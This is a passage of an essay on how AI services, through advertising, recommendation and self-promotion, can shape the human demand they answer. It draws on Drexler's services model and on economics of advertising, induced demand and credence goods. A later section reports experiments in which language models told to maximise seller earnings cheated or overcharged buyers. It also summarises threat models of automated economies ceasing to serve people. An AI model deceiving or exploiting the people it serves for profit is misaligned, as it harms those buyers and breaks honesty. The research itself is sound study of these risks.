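# AI services that shape the human demand they are meant to answer

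## Why would tying AI to human requests protect people, and what is the objection?

AI services are artificial intelligence systems that perform tasks for someone, such as translating a letter, ranking search results, writing a program or booking a flight. Some writers on AI safety think that very capable AI could stay useful and under control if it took the form of many services, each with a limited job, that together acted only on what people asked for. But advertising, recommendation and persuasion are services too, and they change what people ask for. If some services produce the requests that others answer, requiring a human request may protect people less than it seems to.

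Tying AI to human requests is appealing because of the fear that an automated economy could stop serving people. Andrew Critch, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, imagined automated firms forming a self-sufficient "production web", trading more and more with one another until even their boards cannot tell whether the firms are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a quieter version, in which output keeps growing while AI systems do the work, make more of the economic decisions, and neglect human needs.

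### The services model

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, describes advanced AI in terms of services, meaning tasks that a system performs for a client. Most earlier writing on the subject had assumed a single general-purpose agent that improves itself and pursues goals in the world. A service typically delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time. Drexler's recurring example is translation, where the job ends once the system has produced the translated text. A superb translator might need to know a great deal about law, engineering and human motives, but that knowledge gives it no aim beyond translating the text.

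The bounds matter because of a standard argument about dangerous AI, which Drexler takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An agent with almost any long-range goal has reason to preserve itself, gather resources and keep its goal from changing, because these help it succeed. Drexler accepts this for goals of indefinite scope and duration. But for a system whose task ends after one sentence, hoarding computers would waste effort, and developers who optimise for speed and cost will tend to suppress such behaviour.

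Drexler argues that limited services can add up to general ability because one of those services is to build new ones. Systems interpret a person's request, model what people would approve of, suggest designs, ask for clarification, build and test the product, monitor it in use and upgrade it based on feedback. Each of these steps is itself a bounded task. Services can also use one another's output. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) includes a simple diagram of the model in which the output of one service becomes the input of the next, and each optimises only a short-term goal.

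On this view, every chain of clients eventually leads back to a person. Drexler writes of new services arising "in response to human demand", and he names human requests, inferred preferences and feedback from use as the guides to what a new service is for. He was mainly addressing the rogue agent, not the runaway economy, but the idea can easily be extended to an economy in which a machine makes steel for another machine only because a person wanted a car.

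McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, gives that thought a precise form. He considers an economy with no human workers or managers, and compares purchases to votes on what the machines should make. The economy's objective is consumption weighted by price, the sum Σ pᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is the amount of good i left for consumers after production has used what it needs, and pᵢ is the price at which consumers buy exactly that amount. Goods that only machines use, such as engines that go straight into cars, get a consumer price of zero. McAllester then applies the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich's result that production is at an optimum, in the sense that no small change would improve it, exactly when each of these internal goods can be given a "shadow price" such that every running process breaks even and no idle process could turn a profit. The shadow price of an engine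 reflects what it adds to the things people buy, so the value of trade among the machines comes from human purchases.

McAllester sets aside the obvious complaint that rich people get more votes than poor ones. He also leaves open whether automated pursuit of the objective might have "alignment vulnerabilities", and shaping demand is a strong candidate for one.

### Two guarantees

Two claims about human requests are easy to confuse. The first is that people are the source of the requests, so any activity can be traced back to a human who typed, clicked, bought or approved something. The second is that the requests track people's interests, so a system that answers them tends to leave people better off. The services model gives good grounds for the first claim. The second also requires that people mostly ask for what is good for them and that the system does not redirect their requests.

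In McAllester's formula, the premise enters through the price pᵢ, which reflects how much consumers will pay for a good but not why. If a campaign makes people willing to pay more for an unchanged good, pᵢ rises and the rule directs more resources to making it, just as it would if the good had improved.

Looking behind a request to what the person really wanted beforehand may not rescue the promise about interests, because there may not always be such a want to find. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) draw on work in psychology and economics to argue that people build many of their preferences as they act and choose. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, though the odds are identical. After a choice, they often come to value the chosen option more, especially if their first preference was weak.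 Even asking people what they want can change the answer. Preferences also range from momentary urges through practical goals and a sense of identity to lasting values, and these layers can conflict.

All wants have a history of influence. This undermines the idea that a service can simply find out what people already want and provide it, but it also means that critics cannot object to influence as such. Schools and public-health campaigns set out to change what people want, and Kanwal and Tran treat some shaping of this kind as legitimate. Kulveit and colleagues similarly concede that culture largely determines what people want, but say one can still ask which cultural patterns leave people better off.

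### The loop

The objection is that one AI service shapes what people want, people then ask a second service for it, and the money from the sale pays for more of this influence.

Suppose a man who runs twice a week asks an AI assistant about his sore calves. The assistant sensibly advises him to rest, stretch and build up distance slowly. Below the answer is an advertisement for recovery boots, inflatable leggings that squeeze the legs. He ignores it. Over the next few weeks, his video feed fills with athletes wearing the boots, because the ranking system has detected that runners stop scrolling for such clips. He begins to feel that serious runners own a pair. One evening he asks for the best recovery boots under $300, and a shopping agent (an AI system that searches, compares or buys on a person's behalf) compares six models and orders one. The manufacturer spends part of its margin on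 next month's advertising, and the advertising system gains another example of the kind of person who buys.

The runner is invented, but most of the systems in his example exist. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, surveyed what companies had documented as of May 2026. OpenAI was testing labelled ads below ChatGPT's answers for eligible users of its Free and Go plans, and said the ads do not influence the answers. Microsoft used the whole conversation in a session to trigger ads in Copilot. Meta said it may use people's conversations with its AI to personalise content and ads across its platforms, and Perplexity let US users buy products without leaving the service. Anthropic, by contrast, had promised to keep its assistant Claude free of ads.

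AI companies have a clear financial incentive to shape demand. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) points to the high cost of training and running language models, and to usage that grows faster than revenue. Companies are now experimenting with sponsored content, though chat advertising was earlier described as a "last resort". The paper also cites a figure of roughly 23 percent for the share of consumers who made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025.

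Every system in the runner's story can be a bounded service. The advertising system picks one ad for one page, the ranking system orders one feed, and the shopping agent makes one purchase and stops. They can learn from results and still be services. Sotala (2020), in a short entry explaining Drexler's term, counts even episodic reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error over limited runs, as services. All of these systems can work without a plan for the runner's life. Money goes to the services that bring in sales, and developers improve the ones that earn. Drexler uses "tropisms" for tendencies that emerge across a whole system from local incentives without any agent intending them, such as the acquisition of resources. The manufacture of demand would fit this description well.

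A defender of the services model can fairly say that the boots might work. The man may be delighted with them, and if he isn't, he can return them and write a harsh review, which is the sort of feedback Drexler's development process is supposed to use. This limits the objection, but the loop can still operate when the product is useful, because it requires only that the money for persuasion depend on the sale and not on the state of the man's calves. Sales should track benefits fairly closely where buyers can judge a product quickly and return it cheaply, but there is much less reason to expect this where they can't.

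### Requests, wants and kinds of influence

The runner's case helps to separate five words that ordinary speech often mixes up.

- A request is what a person asks an AI service to do, whether by typing, clicking, buying or approving. The runner's sentence about boots was a request, and so was his approval of the order.
- Demand is the sum of the requests and purchases people make at given prices, whatever caused them. His order adds one pair to the demand for boots.
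- A preference is a person's ranking of the options. He would now rather have the boots than the money. A month earlier he would have kept the money.
- An interest is something that is good for a person, even if the person asks for something else. Healthy legs are in his interest, and so is having savings.
- A need is an interest serious enough that going without it does harm. He needs time to recover between runs. He probably doesn't need the boots.

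The philosopher Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), drew similar distinctions between what designers could have an AI system follow. A system that follows a person's instructions does what the person says, and one that follows their expressed intentions does what they mean. A system could also follow the person's preferences, interests or values, and all five can diverge. For example, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that clicking on a link may neither benefit a person nor reflect their values.

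*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence about those things and can stand in for them, but should not itself be the target. That evidence is good only when the preference comes mostly from the person's own values and reasons. If a campaign produced his preference for a pair of boots, the fact that he wants them is less reliable evidence that they serve something he cares about.

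Campaigns work in different ways. Informing gives the runner facts that help him get what he already wants, such as that the boots exist, cost $280 and take half an hour to use. Framing changes the emphasis but not the facts, for instance by presenting the boots as what professionals wear. Steering an action changes what he does next, as when the assistant opens a shop page instead of a page about stretching. Changing a preference alters what he wants, for instance by making him see owning the boots as part of being a real runner. One message can do several of these at once, so an advertisement that tells him the boots exist may also make him want them.

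Qiu and Mei arrange commercial influence in a similar order, from product mentions through framing and the redirection of behaviour to long-term preference shaping. They measure it as a difference between two probabilities:

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

The first term is the chance that the system recommends product x, or that the user selects it, under an intervention π. The second is the same chance with no intervention. Here u stands for the user's preferences and c for the context, such as the conversation so far. A product mention acts on x directly, framing acts on the range of products and descriptions the user sees, and redirection moves the user into a new context.

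Preference shaping changes u, which makes its influence hard to measure. An auditor who arrives after the campaign and takes the runner's present preferences as the baseline may find no influence at all, because the runner now wants the boots the agent recommends. To detect the influence, the auditor would need to know what the runner would have wanted without the campaign. Qiu and Mei find that companies and researchers have focused on product mentions, the most visible kind of influence, and that the kinds that matter most for autonomy remain poorly understood. They also warn against treating all commercial influence as harmful, since a person with little time and too many options may welcome a system that suggests the right product.

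### What Drexler foresaw

Drexler anticipated this problem in his report's chapter on the risks of AI services. Section 14.7 covers "seductive and addictive" applications, which harm people who welcome them. His examples from the time were AI that makes games more addictive, builds comfortable filter bubbles, and tunes messages for appeal without regard to truth. He expected "enormous scope" for advanced systems "to please the people they harm", and he thought the remedies might raise intractable questions of values and policy.

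In Section 26.7, Drexler argues that human oversight adds value to design work because finding out what people want is part of the job. But he adds that even systems that provide "what people think they want" can turn out badly. Competition for market share can make them seductive without any malice, much as it favours news that spreads regardless of truth and food that stimulates appetite regardless of health. Elsewhere in the report, he suggests building advisers that gain nothing from having their advice accepted, though he grants that competition may favour the more appealing kind.

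If the objection is right, more is at stake than Section 14.7 suggests. That section presents seductive services as one of several kinds of harmful application, bad for their users and for society. But Drexler also relies on requests, inferred preferences and user feedback to guide the development of new services. A service that changes what people ask for therefore affects not only its own users' time and money but also the instructions that developers, human or automated, use to decide what to build next.

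## Does a want count for less because a seller created it?

Economists were arguing about created wants long before AI services could create them. The most famous critic of such wants is John Kenneth Galbraith, who argued in *The Affluent Society* (1958) that rich countries had come to overrate the production of goods. The usual defence of increasing production was that it satisfies people's wants. Galbraith answered that production also creates many of those wants, so it deserves little credit for satisfying them. He called this the dependence effect.

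Galbraith did not object to silly wants as such. If demons gave a man a passion for silk shirts one morning and for chamber pots the next, there would be every reason to find him both. But if the man had bred the demons himself, and each new shirt stirred them to greater efforts, he might do better with fewer demons than with more shirts. Galbraith also compared people who praise production for meeting the wants it creates to an onlooker who applauds a squirrel for keeping up with a wheel it is turning itself.

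Wants come to depend on production partly because people want more when they see their neighbours buy more. Firms also create wants deliberately, through advertising and salesmanship. Galbraith thought spending to create demand for a product had become as important to business strategy as spending to make it.

His stronger conclusion is that wants which advertising can create are not very urgent, since nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food. His weaker one is that economists can no longer assume higher production makes people better off, since people then have more wants to satisfy as well as more goods.

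### Hayek's reply

Friedrich Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, agreed that people learn most of their wants from the society around them, but denied that this makes the wants unimportant. He thought that innate wants are probably confined to food, shelter and sex, and that people learn to want everything else because they see others enjoying it. Nobody wanted literature before there was any, and Hayek admitted that his own taste for Jane Austen came from outside himself. If a want were unimportant because production had created it, novels, music and painting would be unimportant too.

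Hayek also rejected the suggestion that producers determine what people want. Each producer tries to, but competes with all the others and with the example of the buyer's neighbours. Hayek thought the neighbours' example was much more powerful. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a producer could decide what consumers will want. This part of his reply depends on people facing many competing influences, so it would be weaker for someone who took most of their advice from one AI assistant.

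Hayek's examples refute the strong conclusion by showing that a want can come entirely from other people and still matter a great deal. He also recalled Europeans who went without enough food to dress respectably, which is awkward for Galbraith's claim that hunger makes people immune to persuasion. It is a little awkward for Hayek too, because it shows people putting a learned want ahead of a need.

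The weak conclusion still holds, because a purchase shows that the buyer preferred the product to the money at the time, not that the buyer is better off than if the want had never arisen. A woman who learns to love Austen gains a pleasure she would have missed, while the man with the demons only gets back to where he was before they came. Both learned their wants and satisfied them, so something else must explain the difference.

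### Can advertising work without changing tastes?

Some economists doubt that advertising changes tastes at all. *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell, 2003), a survey of the field, explains that most economists in the first half of the twentieth century thought advertising changed tastes and built brand loyalty, which let firms charge more. In the 1960s, Chicago School economists argued instead that advertising mainly informs. Buyers often don't know what is on sale or at what price, and an advertisement can save them the effort of finding out. On this view, an advertisement for recovery boots may create demand without creating a want, because the runner already wanted fresher legs.

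*Advertising, the matchmaker* (Anand and Shachar, 2011) found that an informative advertisement for a television show can make a viewer less likely to choose the show, which is hard to explain if advertisements only persuade. But Bagwell cites studies that found little hard information in magazine and television advertising, and he concludes that no single view of advertising fits every market.

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, went further and tried to explain advertising, addiction and fashion without supposing that tastes ever change. In their model, people ultimately want things like prestige or relief from soreness, and they produce these by combining goods with their own time and knowledge. In the simplest case:

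Z = g(A) · x  and  π = p / g(A)

Here x is the amount of the product a person buys at price p, A is the amount of advertising, and Z is the amount of relief the person expects from the product. The function g gives the relief the person expects from each unit of the product, so π is the apparent price of relief. Suppose a foam roller costs $60 and a runner believes it will give her 10 units of relief, at $6 a unit. An advertisement then convinces her that it will give her 12. Relief now seems to cost $5 a unit, and she is more likely to buy the roller even though she wants relief exactly as much as before.

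Stigler and Becker offered this theory in direct opposition to Galbraith, but they allowed that the buyer's belief may be wrong. If the roller still gives 10 units, the advertiser has misled the buyer about the product without changing her tastes. Under their theory, the worry is about false beliefs rather than false wants, but a buyer can lose money either way.

Stigler and Becker's account of addiction does more to distinguish a taste for Austen from the wants created by Galbraith's demons. Listening to good music makes a person better able to appreciate it, so later listening is more rewarding. Each dose of heroin reduces the euphoria from later doses, and under some conditions a person will use more and more while enjoying it less and less. This is close to Galbraith's squirrel wheel. Stigler and Becker can therefore call one habit beneficial and the other harmful without asking who introduced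 the person to either. They also argue that someone who accurately foresaw the harm and still chose heroin would be better off than if others had prevented it, so the answer depends a good deal on what buyers can foresee.

Becker and Murphy (1993), in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, also assumed that tastes are fixed, but they treated advertisements as things that people consume along with the product. A glamorous advertisement can add to the enjoyment of a pair of jeans, much as popcorn adds to the enjoyment of a film. An advertisement is a "good" if people would pay to see it and a "bad" if they would have to be paid to see it. By this test, much television advertising is a bad, and broadcasters compensate viewers for watching it by providing programmes.

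Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes*, an article on the theory, explains that advertisements can raise demand even when they cause anxiety, envy or guilt, much as divorce or unemployment can lead people to drink more. Suppose a runner is content with her old shoes and rates her situation at 10. An advertisement makes her feel shabby, which lowers the rating to 6. New shoes would raise it to 9, even after accounting for their price. She is right to buy them, but she still ends up worse off than if she had never seen the advertisement. The economist John Quiggin concluded in *Becker and Murphy on Advertising* (2006) that the model supports Galbraith in most respects, although its creators don't present it that way.

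### Judging by earlier and later tastes

If advertising changes tastes, an economist judging whether a campaign did any good must decide which tastes to use. In *Advertising and Welfare* (1976, published in a journal in 1978), Dixit and Norman tried both the tastes buyers had before the advertising and those they had after it, counting the seller's profits as well as the buyers' gains. They found that firms advertise too much even by the tastes the advertising created.

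To illustrate the method, suppose a single firm makes foam rollers for $20 each and can sell q of them at a price of 100 − q dollars. It earns the most by selling 40 at $60, for a profit of $1,600. A campaign then makes every buyer willing to pay $20 more, so the firm can sell q rollers at 120 − q dollars. It now earns the most by selling 50 at $70, for a profit of $2,500. The campaign has raised profit by $900, before subtracting its own cost.

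The higher price moves money from buyers to the firm, so it doesn't change the total. The campaign changes the total by the value of the ten extra rollers, minus the cost of making and advertising them. Judged by the earlier tastes, these rollers are worth between $50 and $60 each, or $550 altogether. Making them costs $200, which leaves $350 before the cost of the campaign. Judged by the later tastes, they are worth between $70 and $80 each, or $750 altogether, which leaves $550 after the same production cost.

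| | Campaign costs $450 | Campaign costs $700 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the firm's profit | +$450 | +$200 |
| Change in total welfare, by earlier tastes | −$100 | −$350 |
| Change in total welfare, by later tastes | +$100 | −$150 |

If the campaign costs $450, it is wasteful judged by the buyers' earlier tastes but worthwhile judged by their later ones. If it costs $700, it is wasteful by both standards, but the firm would still profit from running it. In both cases the buyers lose $550 by their earlier tastes and $350 by their later ones, so the one positive total in the table comes from the firm's profits.

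The firm is too keen to advertise because $400 of its $900 gain comes from charging $10 more for the 40 rollers that it would have sold anyway. For a small increase in advertising, Bagwell gives the general relation as

ΔW ≈ ΔΠ − q₀Δp

where ΔW is the change in total welfare, ΔΠ the change in profit after paying for the advertising, q₀ the number of units already sold and Δp the rise in price. The choice of standard hardly matters here, because the two disagree only about the few extra units. A firm that maximises profit will keep advertising until a little more would add nothing to profit. At that point ΔΠ is zero, so if advertising raises the price, the last bit of it did more harm than good.

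### Replies to Dixit and Norman

The argument works only if the price rises, and Bagwell finds the evidence mixed on whether advertising raises prices. Fisher and McGowan (1979), in a comment on *Advertising and Welfare*, objected more fundamentally that people may value the advertising itself. In the example, the 40 people who would have bought a roller anyway also became willing to pay $20 more each, perhaps because the campaign gave them something real, such as the pleasure of owning what professional athletes own. Counting that pleasure adds $800 to the total, so the $700 campaign, wasteful by both earlier calculations, produces a net gain of $650.

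In a response quoted in *Advertising and Consumer Welfare* (Alston, Chalfant and Piggott, 1997), Dixit and Norman agreed that the real issue was whether people have preferences about advertising or whether advertising "merely shifts preferences over goods". They also suspected that some economists would choose the first answer because they disliked the implications of the second. Sales figures for the rollers can't show which answer is right, since the same people would pay the same prices in both cases.

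Shapiro (1980), in another comment on *Advertising and Welfare*, showed that the method can miss gains when there is more than one buyer. The method assumes that the rollers were already going to the people who would value them most after the campaign. But suppose an advertisement reaches a runner who had never heard of foam rollers and would pay $110 for one, while a customer who values hers at $65 stops buying when the price rises to $70. Sales are unchanged, so Dixit and Norman's calculation shows no benefit, even though the roller has gone to someone who values it $45 more.

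This example also suggests that the right standard depends on what the advertising did. Tremblay and Tremblay's textbook chapter *Advertising and Welfare* (2012) recommends judging by earlier tastes when advertising is purely persuasive and by later tastes when it gives useful information. Someone who learns that broccoli is healthy was already getting the benefit, so her later judgement is the better guide. This is sensible, but an economist then has to know how a want came about before choosing the standard. The wording of an advertisement may not reveal this because, as Stigler and Becker point out, a simple and accurate statement can be highly persuasive.

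Neither the tastes people had before a seller influenced them nor the tastes they had afterward are the right standard for every case. Judging by earlier tastes would count against a teacher who gets a bored child to love poetry. Using later tastes makes it too easy for persuaders to justify themselves, because the more they make people want a product, the more good they appear to have done by supplying it. Markets, including those in McAllester's automated economy, use later tastes by default, since people pay according to what they want when they buy.

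In *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics*, Steedman (2011) argues that economists should ask how people came by their preferences even when the two standards agree. In one of his models, a seller uses up some of his own goods to change a buyer's tastes and so gets a better rate of exchange. The buyer can end up with less of everything, which is worse by any ordinary tastes. Steedman distinguishes giving true information about a product from trying to change someone's deeper preferences. A belief about a product can be checked against the facts, but there may be no correct set of deeper preferences to compare with the new one. He notes that some philosophers object to attempts to change deeper preferences because they override a person's autonomy, even if the person is pleased with the result.

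Hayek was right that a want is not worthless just because someone else created it, so it is not enough to object that advertising made the runner want the recovery boots. A better objection would be that the campaign misled him about what the boots do, or made him unhappy with a routine he had enjoyed. Both objections depend on how the campaign worked and what it did to him, which cannot be learned from his order for the boots.

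## What happens when the seller also tells the buyer what is needed?

The runner can try the recovery boots and send them back if his legs feel no better, but a patient usually can't tell whether she needs the operation her surgeon recommends. If she has it and recovers, she may never learn whether she would have recovered anyway. The surgeon also earns money by operating. Economists call it supplier-induced demand when a seller's advice leads people to buy things they would not otherwise have wanted. They have studied it mostly in medicine, but the same conflict of interest arises when an AI service recommends more use of itself.

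### Doctors, beds and income

Kenneth Arrow described the underlying problem in his 1963 article on the economics of medical care. Doctors know far more than patients about what a treatment will do, so patients can't inspect what they are buying. Arrow thought this helped to explain why people expect a doctor's advice to be free of self-interest but don't expect the same of a shopkeeper's.

At about the same time, the American health researcher Milton Roemer and his colleagues noticed that places with more hospital beds per person also had more days in hospital per person. The finding became known as Roemer's law, which holds that where people have insurance, any hospital bed that is built will be filled. Johnson and Rehavi (2016), in *Physicians Treating Physicians*, credit the concept of induced demand to Robert Evans, who wrote about it in 1974.

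Roemer's pattern doesn't prove that anyone induced demand. Planners may build hospitals where more people are ill, and doctors may settle where patients can pay. Extra beds also shorten waiting lists, so some of the additional patients may have already needed care. In 1994, David Dranove and Paul Wehner applied a standard test for induced demand to childbirth. The test seemed to show that obstetricians were causing pregnancies, which showed how misleading such comparisons could be.

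A theory of inducement also has to explain why doctors don't recommend surgery to everyone. Thomas McGuire and Mark Pauly's 1991 model assumes that doctors like income but dislike talking patients into care they don't need. In a simple version, a doctor keeps inducing demand until

m · U_Y = −U_I

Here m is the profit on one more induced treatment, U_Y is how much the doctor values another dollar, and −U_I is the discomfort of inducing a little more. A doctor whose income falls values each dollar more and will put up with more discomfort to earn it. A cut in fees therefore discourages inducement by making each induced treatment less profitable, but also encourages it by lowering the doctor's income.

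Both effects may occur in practice. NBER's *Lower Medicaid Fees Lead to Fewer Cesarean Births*, a research summary, contrasts two American public insurance programmes. Doctors provided more care to make up for lower fees from Medicare, which covers older people and provides much of some doctors' income. Medicaid, which covers poorer people, is a smaller part of most practices, and lower Medicaid fees led to fewer caesareans.

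### Evidence from childbirth

Obstetricians in the United States usually earn about $400 to $500 more for a caesarean than for a vaginal delivery. Jonathan Gruber and Maria Owings (1996) used the fall in American birth rates after 1970 to test whether obstetricians perform more caesareans when their incomes drop, because the fall cut those incomes without making individual mothers sicker. They found that a 10 percent fall in births raised the chance of a caesarean by about 0.6 percentage points. Johnson and Rehavi summarise the same study as finding that a 5 percent fall in income raised the chance by one percentage point.

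Johnson and Rehavi instead studied patients who are hard to mislead, using hospital records from California and Texas to compare mothers who were doctors with other highly educated mothers. The doctors were 7 to 9 percent less likely to have a caesarean. They were just as willing to attempt labour, and the gap came from operations that obstetricians decided on after labour had begun, when a patient can hardly go elsewhere for a second opinion. Among the mothers who were doctors, those in the most relevant specialties had the lowest caesarean rates.

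Money also affected how often doctors performed caesareans. About 15 percent of Californian births took place in hospitals owned by a health insurer, which bore the cost of surgery and paid most of its doctors a salary. Mothers who were not doctors had fewer caesareans there than in hospitals that profited from the operation, while mothers who were doctors had the same rate in both. The mothers who were doctors also had fewer complications, as did their babies, so they do not seem to have missed out on useful surgery.

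Johnson and Rehavi's model explains this pattern through the obstetrician's uncertainty about what the patient knows. An uninformed patient accepts any recommendation, while an informed one refuses unnecessary surgery and thinks less of whoever suggested it. Their assumptions imply that an obstetrician will recommend an unnecessary caesarean when

(1 − p)π > 2p · g(d)

where p is the chance that the patient is informed, π is the extra profit from surgery, d is how far she is from needing it, and g(d) is the approval that good advice would earn from an informed patient. The 2 appears because bad advice loses that approval and earns equal disapproval. Borderline cases are the most tempting, since d is small.

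### How large is the effect?

Sceptics have good reason to doubt that inducement explains much of medical spending. A study by Gruber and two colleagues found that paying $100 more for a caesarean than for a vaginal delivery raised the caesarean rate among Medicaid patients by 0.7 percentage points. *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Delivery* repeated the analysis with the same data and found that coincidental trends explained much of the result. It estimated an increase of about one percentage point for an extra $1,000 in current dollars.

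Birth rates and caesarean rates then fell together between 1989 and 1996, although Gruber and Owings's result suggests that they should move in opposite directions. The spread of managed care, which reduced the financial reward for operating, may account for this, but this explanation came after the fact. Competition has not had a consistent effect either. *How does market competition affect supplier-induced demand?* cites a Taiwanese study in which more doctors meant less inducement and a Japanese one in which hospitals facing more rivals with MRI machines did more scans to recover the cost of their own machines.

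Even Johnson and Rehavi's gap is modest. Roughly one birth in three is a caesarean, so 7 to 9 percent fewer would mean two or three fewer operations per hundred births. Their evidence that some inducement occurs is still strong, because without it, it would be hard to explain why money affects the treatment of ordinary mothers but not of mothers who are doctors. But most doctors evidently induce much less demand than their patients' ignorance would allow.

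### Taxis and broken computers

Medicine is one of many markets for what Michael Darby and Edi Karni called credence goods in 1973. These are goods or services whose need or quality the buyer cannot judge even after buying them. *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods* distinguishes three ways for sellers to exploit this. They can provide more than the buyer needs (overtreatment), too little to solve the problem (undertreatment), or charge for more than they provided (overcharging).

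Taxi rides are easier to study than operations, because a researcher can work out the right route and fare. *Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas 2013) describes an experiment in Athens in which undercover passengers took 348 rides. Some only named a destination, others added in Greek that they didn't know the city, and a third group said the same in English. Drivers hardly ever took the apparent locals on detours, but the detours for the other two groups were about twice as long on average. Most drivers were honest, but about one in five of the apparent foreigners paid too much for the distance driven, compared with one in twenty of the other passengers.

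Sellers also overcharge more often when someone else seems to be paying. In *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2013) ran another 256 rides in which every passenger asked for a receipt and half also said their employer would reimburse them. Mentioning the employer made overcharging about 13 percent more likely but didn't lengthen the routes.

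Computer repairers responded more strongly. *Insurance causes costs of services to rise* (2016), a release from the University of Cologne, reports that researchers took computers with the same broken memory module to 61 Austrian repair shops. The average bill was €70.17 for customers who said they were paying the bill themselves and €128.68 for those who mentioned insurance. Five shops did unnecessary repairs for the insured customers, but most of the difference came from labour. Among shops that itemised their hours, the average time billed for the same job was 33 minutes without insurance and 61 minutes with it.

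### What would remove the gain?

Suppose 100 people bring their cars to a garage. Half need a minor repair, which costs the garage $30 and sells for $50, and half need a major one, which costs $90 and sells for $150. The garage earns $20 on a minor repair and $60 on a major one, so it earns $4,000 if it advises everyone honestly. If it tells everyone to have the major repair, it earns $6,000. The 50 customers who needed only a minor repair pay $5,000 too much between them. The garage keeps $2,000 of this, and the other $3,000 goes on parts and labour that nobody needed.

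Making the garage liable for leaving a car broken would not help these customers, because the major repair fixes every car. It would protect those with major problems from a garage that did the minor repair and billed them for the major one, earning $120 each time.

Letting customers verify which repair the garage did would stop the false billing, but a customer can watch a mechanic install a part without knowing whether her car needed it. Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer's theory of credence goods shows how verification can still lead to honest advice. If the garage charged $70 for the minor repair and $130 for the major one, it would earn $40 on either and gain nothing by lying. Customers who understood this would choose garages that earn the same on both repairs. But to identify them, customers would need to know each garage's costs, and few do.

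Separating advice from sale more directly removes the gain from recommending a major repair. An independent inspector who charges everyone $15 has no financial reason to prefer one. But customers then pay for an inspection as well as a repair, and paying the inspector a commission can easily undo the benefit. With a commission of 10 percent of the repair bill, the inspector would receive $5 for recommending a minor repair and $15 for a major one.

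Second opinions deter bad advice only if enough customers get them. Suppose a fraction s of customers check with an honest rival and leave if the garage has misled them. Bad advice to someone with a minor problem then earns 60(1 − s) dollars on average, against 20 for honest advice, so it is more profitable until two-thirds of customers check. As garages become more honest, customers gain less from checking and may stop.

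The prospect of repeat business deters unnecessary repairs only if customers might discover them. If a customer has a 10 percent chance of discovering one that earns the garage $40, the garage has a 10 percent chance of losing her future business. Honesty is more profitable only if that business would bring in more than $400 in profit, the equivalent of twenty minor repairs. *Doing Less for More* (2025) models a seller who exploits repeat visits by first recommending an inadequate cheap treatment, knowing that the customer may come back for the expensive one because finding another expert takes time and money.

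### Language models as expert sellers

In McGuire and Pauly's model, doctors limit how much demand they induce partly because they dislike doing it. An AI service has no such restraint unless its developers build one in, and recent experiments suggest that this matters.

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, had people and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet play a game much like the garage example. Each seller knew whether a buyer had a big or small problem, set prices for two treatments, and chose which to provide and which to charge for. When people played the sellers, only 15 to 20 percent overcharged, although doing so was always profitable. Claude, told to maximise the seller's earnings, always provided the cheap treatment and charged for the expensive one if the rules allowed it. Fewer human buyers were willing to deal with the AI sellers, and those who did fared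 worse. Total gains for a group of four buyers fell from 7.4 with human sellers to 3.6 with the AI, while sellers' earnings rose from 3.2 to 5.2.

Most human sellers let the AI decide for them when they could. When they could also pick its goal, many told it to maximise the combined earnings of buyer and seller. When buyers could see these goals, the share of sellers choosing a purely self-interested AI fell from 53 to 11 percent. Disclosure worked here because the experimenter guaranteed that the stated goal was the real one, a guarantee buyers don't have when a company describes its own assistant.

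In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) used AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as both buyers and sellers. In a single round, sellers with no stated goal always intended to cheat. Buyers stayed out of the market when there were no rules, but all of them took part when sellers were liable for solving the problem. Over 16 rounds, falling prices brought most buyers into the market even without liability, and they kept buying from sellers who cheated them. The table compares the share of possible gains from trade each market achieved, using earlier results from human players.

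| Rules over 16 rounds | People | AI, no stated goal | AI, own earnings | AI, joint earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, anonymous sellers | 13% | 47% | 50% | 87% |
| None, identifiable sellers | 14% | 78% | 19% | 85% |
| Verifiable treatment, anonymous sellers | 34% | 9% | 20% | 95% |
| Verifiable treatment, identifiable sellers | 46% | 50% | 35% | 84% |

Verification helped people a good deal but often made the AI markets worse. The AI buyers focused on the low prices and ignored what the margins implied about the seller's incentives. Being able to recognise a seller from earlier rounds helped when the sellers had no stated goal, but cut the buyers' total income from $160 to $55 when the sellers were maximising their own earnings.

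These results probably overstate how often a deployed assistant would cheat. The prompts told the models to find a strategy for a game between "Player A" and "Player B", which is not much like advising a worried patient, and newer models may behave differently. The most profitable fraud in the game was also undertreatment, whereas an AI service that promotes itself is more likely to sell too much. The most useful finding is that the same model was almost always dishonest when instructed to pursue one goal and mostly honest when instructed to pursue another.

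### AI services that recommend themselves

A tenant might ask an AI legal service about a clause in her lease, and the service might answer and then recommend its own $80 review of the whole contract. She can see the price and confirm that the review took place, but she can't tell whether she needed it. This makes the review a credence good, like the major repair.

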